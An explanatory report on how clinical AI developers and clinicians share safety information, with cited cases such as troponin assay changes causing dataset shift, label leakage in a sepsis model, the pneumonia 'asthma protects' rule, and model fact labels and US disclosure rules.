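# How AI developers and clinicians share safety information, and why clinicians can notice data shifts that engineers miss

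## What do AI developers and clinicians need to know from each other?

Clinical AI systems are programs that estimate a patient's risk, analyze medical images or draft medical text. Most work from patterns in past patient records or images. Developers (companies, laboratories or teams inside hospitals) build and update these systems but seldom see patients. Frontline clinicians, the nurses and doctors who use the systems while caring for patients, seldom see the data behind them. Each side therefore knows things that matter for safety and that the other cannot easily find out.

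A change in the blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, shows the difficulty. Doctors measure troponin when they suspect a heart attack, and since 2010 many laboratories have replaced the conventional test with a high-sensitivity one. *Cardiac biomarkers of acute coronary syndrome* (Garg, Morris and colleagues, 2017) reports that the newer test detects concentrations 10 to 100 times lower and finds measurable troponin in at least half of healthy people. A detectable level used to point fairly strongly to a heart attack, and now it often does not. *Challenges in high-sensitive troponin assay interpretation for intensive therapy* (Vaz, Guimaraes and Dutra, 2019) lists heart failure, kidney failure, stroke, sepsis and strenuous exercise among the other causes. Clinicians have guidelines for interpreting the results, and look for a level that rises or falls between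 tests and for a second sign, such as a change on the electrocardiogram. A model trained on results from the old test will keep giving a detectable level the same weight until someone retrains it.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used troponin as one example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. They described no deployed model that failed this way, so the example is an inference from the change in the test. They also somewhat overstated the contrast between the older and newer assays. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, they wrote that older assays were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, but Vaz and colleagues cite a study of severe sepsis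 in which the older assay was positive in 60% of patients and the newer one in all of them.

The university hospital in Bonn recorded a large change when it switched troponin assays. In *High-Sensitivity Troponin T Testing*, Zachoval, Dolscheid-Pommerich and colleagues (2020) compared the seven months from October 2016, under the old assay, with the same months a year later, under the new one. The 18,025 cases came from nearly every department. The share with detectable troponin rose from 23.1% to 84.4%, and the share above the cutoff for an abnormal result rose from 20.1% to 46.8%. The units also changed. The old cutoff was 0.05 nanograms per millilitre and the new one was 14 nanograms per litre, so a model given numbers without units would have received 14 for a result at the cutoff, where its training data had 0.05.

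The jump would differ at other hospitals because it depends on which patients they test. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, an analysis of a trial in ten Scottish hospitals, covered only patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or threatened one). The new assay reclassified 1,771 of the 10,360 patients above the threshold, or 17.1%. Hospitals also switched at different times. Europe, Canada and Australasia had high-sensitivity assays from 2010, according to *Prevalence, Determinants, and Clinical Associations of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, while US regulators approved the first in 2017. *Introduction of High-Sensitivity Troponin Assay to Rural Tertiary Care Medical Center* cites a study in which uptake among participating hospitals rose from 3.3% in 2019 to 32.6% in late 2021. A developer with customers in many hospitals would have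 had results from both assays going into the same model for years.

### From old records to a warning on a screen

Suppose a developer wants a model that warns of heart attacks in an emergency department. The developer starts with the records of past patients, called the training data. Each record provides some inputs (age, blood pressure, troponin) and a label, the recorded answer that the model is to predict, which here might be the diagnosis code in the hospital's files. Training finds the weights on the inputs that bring the predictions closest to the labels across all those patients. The finished model takes a new patient's inputs and returns a score, such as a 12% risk. Somebody has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which the system warns the clinician, and the clinician then has to act on the warning, for example by repeating the electrocardiogram or calling a cardiologist.

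No one enters what troponin means at any point in that procedure. The model has a weight for troponin, and that weight stays the same when the laboratory changes its equipment. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned early on, in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, that machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising a relevant change of context and may keep making confident, wrong predictions.

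Retraining on fresh records, the obvious repair, is unreliable when the label has changed too, as it did in Bonn. Coded heart attacks fell from 10.1% to 6.2% of cases, although neither the hospital's procedures nor the national coding rules had changed. Zachoval and colleagues suspected that doctors had begun to dismiss abnormal results because there were now so many, and that they were overlooking type 2 heart attacks, in which the heart needs more oxygen than it gets, and for which the German coding system had no code. They could not confirm either explanation from the records. A model retrained on those records would have learned both the new meaning of troponin and an unplanned change in diagnosis.

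Four measures describe how well such a system does:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates that occur, so that about 12 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12% turn out to have the condition.

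Lowering the alert threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms for healthy ones, so choosing the threshold is partly a clinical decision. Challen and colleagues pointed out that dermatologists knowingly over-diagnose when a mole might be malignant, because a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm. A model trained only for accuracy doesn't account for that difference.

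The Bonn counts show why one measure is not enough. Before the switch, a simple alarm that flagged every patient with detectable troponin would have flagged 2,090 cases. The hospital coded 920 heart attacks in that period, so the alarm's positive predictive value would have been at most 44%. After the switch, it would have flagged 7,559 cases against 554 coded heart attacks, or at most 7%. Both percentages assume that every patient with a coded heart attack had detectable troponin, and the study excluded the type of heart attack that is easiest to see on an electrocardiogram. Sensitivity would hardly have dropped, so a developer who tracked only sensitivity would have seen nothing wrong, while the emergency department got more than three times as many alarms, most of them false.

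### Which systems are in use

The heart-attack model is a risk score, the kind of clinical AI that hospitals have used longest. ONC, the US government office that coordinates health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These hospitals used it within their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient files. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and ONC weighted the answers to allow for that.

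Image readers look for abnormalities in X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. The available count is of products rather than users. The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices, had 1,614 entries on its list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. Radiology accounted for about 76% of authorised devices at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). The number of devices is weak evidence of how much they are used, and the Stanford brief describes clinical adoption as slow.

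Generative AI drafts notes, summarises records and answers questions. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had it in their electronic health records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Later figures come mostly from companies with something to sell, and most count people instead of hospitals. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported that more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for physicians, said they use AI daily, increasingly for clinical questions as well as paperwork. Philips, which makes medical equipment, surveyed 202 US health professionals between February and April 2026 and found that 52% used AI to transcribe notes, according to TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness*.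 Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* described a market-research survey of 120 health systems in which 75% had at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% in 2025. The upward trend is believable, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

Developers and clinicians need to tell each other different things depending on the type of system. A risk score depends on laboratories and record-keeping, while an image reader depends on the scanner. Challen and colleagues describe an eye-scan system that worked on images from one machine but not on images from another until its developers added a step to even out the differences. A system that writes text often has no score or threshold, so the four measures above suit it poorly, and the clinician who reads the draft does much of the checking.

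### Who can see what

Two other groups work between the developer and the clinicians. Hospital IT staff connect the system to the patient record, and the hospital's governance committee approves and monitors AI systems and can switch them off.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's internals, test results, complaints from many hospitals | Patients, and local changes in tests or routines that nobody reports |
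| Hospital IT | Data feeds, software updates, missing or misplaced fields | Whether a value still means the same thing to a doctor |
| Governance committee | Performance figures and reports from across the hospital | Most individual cases, and the inside of a commercial product |
| Frontline clinician | The patient, the rest of the evidence, new habits on the ward | Training data, and error rates over many patients |

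The developer is often the company that supplies the hospital's electronic health record (EHR). Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, ONC found that 80% had some from their EHR developer, 52% had some from other companies and 50% had built their own. Three EHR developers supply four in five US hospitals, and one of them, Epic, supplies half, according to TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation*. So a few companies have models that rely on data from many laboratories whose equipment they do not control. Hospitals, in turn, often cannot inspect the models they buy. Stanford HAI notes that commercial imaging products typically come without access to their training data or internal workings.

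Hospitals often divide responsibility for evaluating AI among several groups. When ONC asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force. IT staff were the least common answer, at 41%, even though they are best placed to see a data feed change. Outside pressure to organise this work better is recent and mild. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI that covers governance, data management and safety monitoring (HIT Consultant, 2026). In the Philips survey, 72% of professionals turned to personal AI tools when their employer's fell short. No committee has approved those tools, and a clinician who spots an error in one may have nobody in the hospital to tell.

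### Four exchanges

Clinicians and laboratory staff know things about the training data that the records seldom contain, such as which assay produced a number, why a colleague ordered the test and what a diagnosis code leaves out. Developers need this information before training starts. A cardiologist in Bonn could easily have explained that type 2 heart attacks had no code of their own. A developer with only the files would have seen patients with raised troponin labelled as not having had a heart attack, and assumed the labels were correct.

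The developer knows what the system is for and where it fails. The governance committee needs this information to decide whether to buy the system and where to turn it on, and frontline clinicians need a shorter version. One line stating that the model was trained on conventional troponin results would let a hospital recognize a problem the day its laboratory changes assay. Physicians ask for this kind of evidence. In an American Medical Association survey cited by HIT Consultant, 88% said robust safety validation was important for wider adoption.

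Developers and clinicians each have information the other needs about how a model's output should be displayed and read. Developers know whether a score of 12 is a calibrated risk or only a rank, and over what period it applies. Clinicians know which screen they look at, when they look at it, and what they could still do about a warning at that point. Stanford HAI reports that clinicians rely heavily on a model's stated certainty, so a badly chosen display can mislead them even when the score is sound. Better displays will not help much if clinicians cannot interpret the figures. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration among the things clinicians should be able to interpret, and finds that hospitals and schools seldom require or test the skills needed for independent evaluation. In the Philips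 survey, 77% of professionals said training for AI tools was unavailable, limited or inconsistent.

Clinicians, governance committees and developers each see only part of a malfunction. A clinician has a single case, a committee may have a dozen, and the developer may have similar complaints from other hospitals that neither the clinician nor the committee has heard about. Clinicians' reports need to reach the developer, who can retrain the model, and the developer needs to share what it learns with every hospital that runs the model. Finlayson and colleagues asked committees to make reporting easy and to let clinicians know that someone has noted their concerns. After a change of assay, the developer's figures might show only that alerts had doubled. An emergency doctor who sees heart attack alerts for one sepsis patient after another, none of whom is having a heart attack, would have a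 good idea why the alerts had increased.

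## What must clinicians tell developers about the training data?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill for the treatment, so the records that developers later use to train models reflect staff decisions and billing rules as well as patients' conditions. For example, a doctor orders a blood test because something looks wrong, a nurse checks one patient every hour and another twice a day, and a coder picks the diagnosis that the billing rules allow. A model trained on these entries learns what staff suspected and did along with how ill the patients were. The people who made the entries can often tell the two apart, even though nothing in the records marks the difference.

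### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and most patients are more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and a history of asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. All eight methods did well. Among the roughly 30% of patients a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

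One of the methods learned if-then rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the program learned a much stranger rule one night, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. He had worked on the project's neural network, a type of model whose internal weights are very hard to interpret.

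Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so the engineers asked about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and come in sooner, and doctors treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this care worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

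A made-up example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose pneumonia kills 15% of asthmatic patients who get ordinary care, 5% of those who get intensive care, and 10% of other patients. If all the asthmatic patients in the records got intensive care, the model will rank them as lower risk than other patients. Now suppose a hospital uses the model to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 7%. The asthmatic patients will lose the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%. If treatment at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, at least 15% of them will die.

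The usual tests would not reveal the problem. A developer would check the model on other patients from the same hospitals, where asthmatic patients had also had intensive care, and would find the predictions accurate and well calibrated. Collecting more records of the same kind or adding the treatment as an input wouldn't help. No asthmatic patient in the example had ordinary care, so the 15% figure appears nowhere in the data. Developers have to learn from doctors that asthma is dangerous.

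The Pittsburgh researchers knew about the general weakness. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that every patient in the database had been in hospital, so their model had learned to predict a low risk of dying as an inpatient. Cooper and colleagues wrote that using such a model for decisions about home treatment required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this by sending patients home at random, because that would have been unethical. The doctors identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

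The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that they knew several ways to correct it for asthma but could not tell what else it had learned. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight, because they could change the weight on asthma by hand. Choosing it sacrificed little accuracy on these records, since the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other.

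Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found better evidence for that caution. They trained a newer type of model on the same records, one that graphs how each input raises or lowers the predicted risk. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but said this needed further investigation.

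Caruana advises against deleting the asthma field before training. He would keep such inputs and edit the finished model, probably because related inputs, such as wheezing, would otherwise take over some of asthma's effect, and nobody would think to look for it there. He also notes that the asthma rule is useful for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care would want to keep it. Clinicians therefore can't say what is wrong with a set of records until the developer tells them which decision the model is meant to inform.

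### What a test order gives away

Laboratory data also reflect clinicians' suspicions. Testing in clinical practice is never random, according to *Testing bias in clinical databases* (Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues, 2010). Hospitals usually collect blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to the 2024 review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Blood drawn at another time often means that somebody was worried. The review cites *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which showed that the time of day at which doctors order a test predicts which patients will die, in some cases better than the test's result does.

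Two patients may have the same normal white-cell count, but one had blood drawn at 6 a.m. with the rest of the ward, and the other at 3 a.m. because a nurse had called the doctor. A model that receives the times can learn to rate the second patient as sicker, and it will often be right. The usefulness of that prediction depends on who gets it. It might help a hospital manager plan how many intensive care beds will be needed tomorrow, but it probably helps less the doctor who ordered the 3 a.m. test, who already knows that something may be wrong.

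A model can pick up the same signal from whether a result exists, even if the data contain no times. The pneumonia database recorded a 0 both for normal values and for values that the medical record did not mention. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing, and the newer model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The researchers worked out the reason from the unusual shape of the graph, but anyone who had helped compile the database could simply have told them.

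Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients whom anaesthetists had put in class 4 (severe, life-threatening disease) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A developer who drops patients with sparse records will therefore end up with an unusually sick group, even though the step looks like sensible data cleaning.

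The meaning of a missing test also depends on where the patient was treated. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a 2022 paper on the reuse of laboratory data, describes how clinicians in first-line care mostly want to rule out serious disease. They order a limited set of tests, and many results are normal. Specialists in academic hospitals order a wider range and get more abnormal results. Someone who knows both settings would expect a model trained on data from one to make errors about patients in the other.

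People can misread these patterns as easily as models can. Researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes later work that traced at least part of the rhythm to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### Label leakage in a sepsis model

A test order is a bigger problem as an input when the system is supposed to warn the person who placed it. Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include signs that clinicians already suspect or know the answer. The clearest measurements of it concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, the electronic records company, built a model that calculates a sepsis score for each inpatient every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics.

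*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of these stays. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers counted four kinds of order as signs that clinicians had recognised the problem: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for microbes) and a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

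The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. The sensitivity and positive predictive value in the table apply to the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6 or more out of 100.

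| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% | – | 6% |
| Before a clinician ordered any of the four | 47% | 20% | 5% |

The first three AUROC figures became well known, but often in a misleading form. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, a news article about the study, reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. That sounds like sensitivity, which was 79% over the whole stay and 38% when counting only scores from before the criteria were met. The article also reports 53% as the share of sepsis patients who received higher scores, but that figure is aproportion of pairs of patients.

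The bottom row of the table shows that 5% of the patients the model flagged before clinicians had ordered anything went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. An alert at that stage therefore gave doctors almost no information about a patient's risk. A 2021 validation at the same hospital had already found that scores often crossed the threshold only after patients had received antibiotics or a lactate test.

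Leakage explains only part of the decline, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 60% to 51%, while that of Epic's model fell from 62% to 47%. By that comparison, the earlier cut-off could account for more than half of the 15-point fall in Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians' orders for most of the rest. The study covers one hospital and the version of the model it ran up to 2020, so the results may not apply to Epic's current product.

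A doctor could have predicted much of this pattern. Clinicians tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect a serious infection, and the model lost the most accuracy when the researchers excluded scores after that order. Clinicians give fluids for many other reasons, and excluding scores after an order for fluids barely changed the model's accuracy (AUROC 61%). Developers need to ask clinicians which inputs appear only after someone suspects an infection, and train and test the model on data recorded before then.

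Images can leak in the same way. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Most of the pneumothorax images in a widely used public collection already showed a drain, and a model trained on the collection did much worse on patients without one, who still need someone to notice their condition. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. A radiologist or a dermatologist would recognise the tube or the ink immediately and know why it was there.

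### When the label is wrong

Errors in the label are harder to find than errors in the inputs because developers use the label to judge whether the model is right, so a model that reproduces a faulty label exactly will get a perfect score.

Sometimes a label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that selected US patients for extra help with complex health needs. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so by predicting costs well, the model underestimated how much help Black patients needed. People who work with patients know many reasons why a very ill patient's care might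 cost little, such as having no transport to the clinic or having given up on getting an appointment.

Diagnosis codes are another weak substitute, because hospitals use them to get paid. When Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to research that Finlayson and colleagues cite. The recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell at the same time. A developer with records from before and after the change might conclude that sepsis had become more common and less deadly, when much of the difference came from how hospitals recorded it. After a move to a new edition of the international disease codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20%.

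Labels can also be wrong. The public X-ray collection with the chest drains got its labels from software that read radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, inspected the images for *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020) and found that many labels did not match them. Part of the reason is that radiologists don't describe everything in an image. They write a report to answer the referring doctor's question, and may leave out a finding that everyone on the ward already knows about.

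Even a few wrong labels can matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a carefully checked set of pneumonia cases with the results of a simple automatic search of the records. The results were close overall, but errors in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially. Manual review found patients who did not belong in the group and others whose data were wrong. Narrowing the group improved the result, although the researchers warned that a much narrower group could introduce other biases. The study concerned research data rather than an AI product, but a developer who trained a model on the search results would have inherited their errors.

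### When to ask clinicians, and what to ask

Developers often consult experts about the data too late. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, for health care and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Nearly all had experienced data cascades, in which an early problem with the data causes a series of later ones. A common cause was that engineers had to interpret the data without knowing enough about the field, and consulted experts only after something had gone wrong. By then, fixing the problem could mean collecting the data again.

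The pneumonia project suggests that it makes sense to consult clinicians twice, before training about where the data come from and afterwards about what the model has learned. Doctors were involved from the start, and clinical experts had chosen asthma as an input because they thought it might affect the risk of death. Still, people noticed the odd pattern only when a program produced a rule they could read. Once the doctors saw the pattern, they could explain it within a single meeting.

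That second review gets harder as models grow. The newer pneumonia model had 56 components, which a doctor could review in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 components, and accepted that experts could not examine them all. They suggest sorting the components by importance and starting at the top. This helps, but a dangerous rule about a rare condition could be far down the list.

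Clinicians' explanations need checking too, since an experienced person can think of a reason for almost any pattern. The newer pneumonia model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement and changes in insurance explained the jump at 67. They suggested that the jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an accident of the model. Developers can sometimes settle such questions by checking records. If the doctors say that asthmatic patients go to intensive care, the developer can count how many did.

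For each input, a clinician who knows the ward or laboratory should be able to answer these questions:

- Why do some patients have this value and others not?
- What does a blank or a zero mean?
- When does the value reach the record, and could a warning still help at that point?
- Do staff order or enter it only once they suspect the condition?
- Do patients with this feature get different treatment, and could that treatment explain their outcomes?

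The label needs questions of its own:

- Who assigned it, and was it for treatment, billing or research?
- Which patients with the condition would not have it?
- Is it the thing the hospital cares about, or something that is easier to count?
- Would the outcome have been the same if staff had made the decision that the model will recommend?
- Would another clinician have chosen the same label?

Experts often disagree on the diagnoses used to train a model. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which experts diagnose inconsistently, so a model has no reliable set of correct diagnoses to learn from. The definition of sepsis is also still disputed, and Kamran and colleagues had to combine two official definitions to decide which patients had it.

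Suppose two radiologists label the same 100 X-rays and disagree on 20. A model that copied the second radiologist perfectly would be only 80% accurate by the first one's labels, and a developer might spend months trying to fix errors that are really differences of opinion. With that much disagreement, a claim that a model is 95% accurate mostly reflects whose labels the developer used. A majority vote among several experts gives each case a single label but hides which cases were difficult. A developer can instead have clinicians label a sample of cases independently, report how often they disagreed, and test the model on the disputed cases separately.

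## What must developers tell clinicians before a system is used?

Before a system goes live, the developer needs to tell its users which patients it suits, what its score means and when to ignore it. Clinicians can explain where the records came from, but not what the developer did with them.

Developers at Duke University wrote a one-page fact sheet after talking with the future users of a model that estimates, on admission, an adult's risk of dying in hospital. They were particularly worried that the model might be used to decide who gets an intensive care bed or whose care to limit, so the sheet warns against this. As with the asthma rule in Pittsburgh, a low score could simply reflect the life-saving treatment that past patients had received. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* presents the sheet as probably the first formal effort of its kind in health care.

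Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, standardized the sheet as the Model Facts label. The one-page label is for clinicians who make decisions with a model's help. *Accelerating health system innovation* compares it to the product information on food and drugs, and lists its fields: the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates risk, how well it performed, directions for use, warnings and other information.

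### A filled-in label

The table applies the same idea to the heart-attack model from the start of the report. The model and all its numbers are imaginary.

| Item | Entry | Why a clinician needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and last change | Version 2.1. On 3 March 2026 the alert threshold went from 15% to 12% | A rise in alerts after that date may come from the new threshold |
| Intended use | Prompting a repeat electrocardiogram in adults with chest pain in the emergency department | Nobody has tested the score for other decisions |
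| Training data | 40,000 adults at two city hospitals, 2019 to 2023 | Staff can judge whether their own patients are similar |
| Inputs | Age, blood pressure, heart rate, and conventional troponin in nanograms per millilitre | A new assay or unit makes the score unreliable |
| Label | A discharge code for heart attack, which leaves out type 2 | A low score does not rule out a type 2 heart attack |
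| Alert threshold | A predicted risk of 12% during this visit | A score of 11% triggers no alert but is not a clean bill of health |
| Performance | In 3,000 later patients, of whom 150 had a heart attack: sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%, positive predictive value 30% | Seven alerts in ten are false, and one heart attack in five triggers none |
| Performance by subgroup | Sensitivity 85% in men (85 of 100) and 70% in women (35 of 50) | The absence of an alert is less reassuring in a woman |
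| Known failures | Frequent false alarms in sepsis and kidney failure | Staff can look for these causes first |
| When not to use it | Under age 18, to decide whom to send home, or after a change of troponin assay until the developer has retested the model | These are the likeliest ways to cause harm |

Clinicians need the counts as much as the percentages. The sample included only 50 women who had a heart attack, so although the measured sensitivity in women was 70%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Reporting only the 70% would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

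The intended use also affects how to read the performance figures. In the emergency department, 5% of patients had a heart attack. Suppose a hospital uses the same model on general wards, where the share is 1%, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99, so its positive predictive value would drop from 30% to under 8%.

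Sendak and colleagues filled in their own label for a sepsis model at Duke. The label warned against using the model in intensive care, where nobody had trained or evaluated it. It also advised hospitals to stop using the model if clinical staff raised concerns about its usefulness, or if there were large, systematic changes in the data. A new troponin assay would meet the second condition.

### What clinicians ask for

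Pathologists gave a similar list to Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), who interviewed 21 of them for *"Hello AI"* before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the AI assistant's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimised it for, and the medical standards behind its judgements, which they called its point of view.

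The pathologists compared using an AI assistant to asking a colleague for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline tissue cancerous will discount that colleague's positive findings a little. The same discount is needed for an AI assistant tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, but the pathologist hasn't worked with it for years and learned its tendencies. This was a small laboratory study, and it recorded what the pathologists wanted to know, which may differ from what they would read on a busy day.

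In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study, participants said that clinicians may overlook or misread even essential facts if these are hard to find or badly structured. They wanted the information to be always available in the software and backed up by presentations, e-learning and practice sessions. One clinician thought doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day. AI experts complained of a language barrier, and clinicians complained of jargon. Participants suggested using statistical terms that doctors learn in training, such as P values and false positives. False positives are a good choice, but doctors could not learn from a P value how often an alert is right.

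### What developers have disclosed

Documentation has often fallen well short of such a list. Lu, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford (2022) gathered 220 recommended items from 15 published guidelines on how to report a clinical model. They found that the documentation for 12 widely used Epic models typically covered barely 40% of the items that applied. It commonly lacked evidence that the models were reliable and fair, which hospitals need. Some of the other omissions may be harmless, because the guidelines served different readers and no hospital needs all 220 items.

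Later audits of other products found similar gaps. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products on sale in Europe between 6% and 61%, with a median of 29%. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. About 47% gave no study design, 53% omitted the training sample size, and 96% lacked demographic information. Hospitals probably know more than these figures suggest, because customers may get more detailed manuals. But the figures do show how little a hospital can find out before it starts negotiating with a vendor.

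### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

US regulators briefly required this kind of disclosure for one large group of systems. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) required developers who offered a predictive tool in certified health-record software to give users access to 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and review their documentation every year.

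The rule reached most US hospitals. More than 96% used certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. But the duty applied to tools supplied as part of that software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A model that a hospital built itself or bought separately could therefore fall outside the rule.

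In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC did so because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

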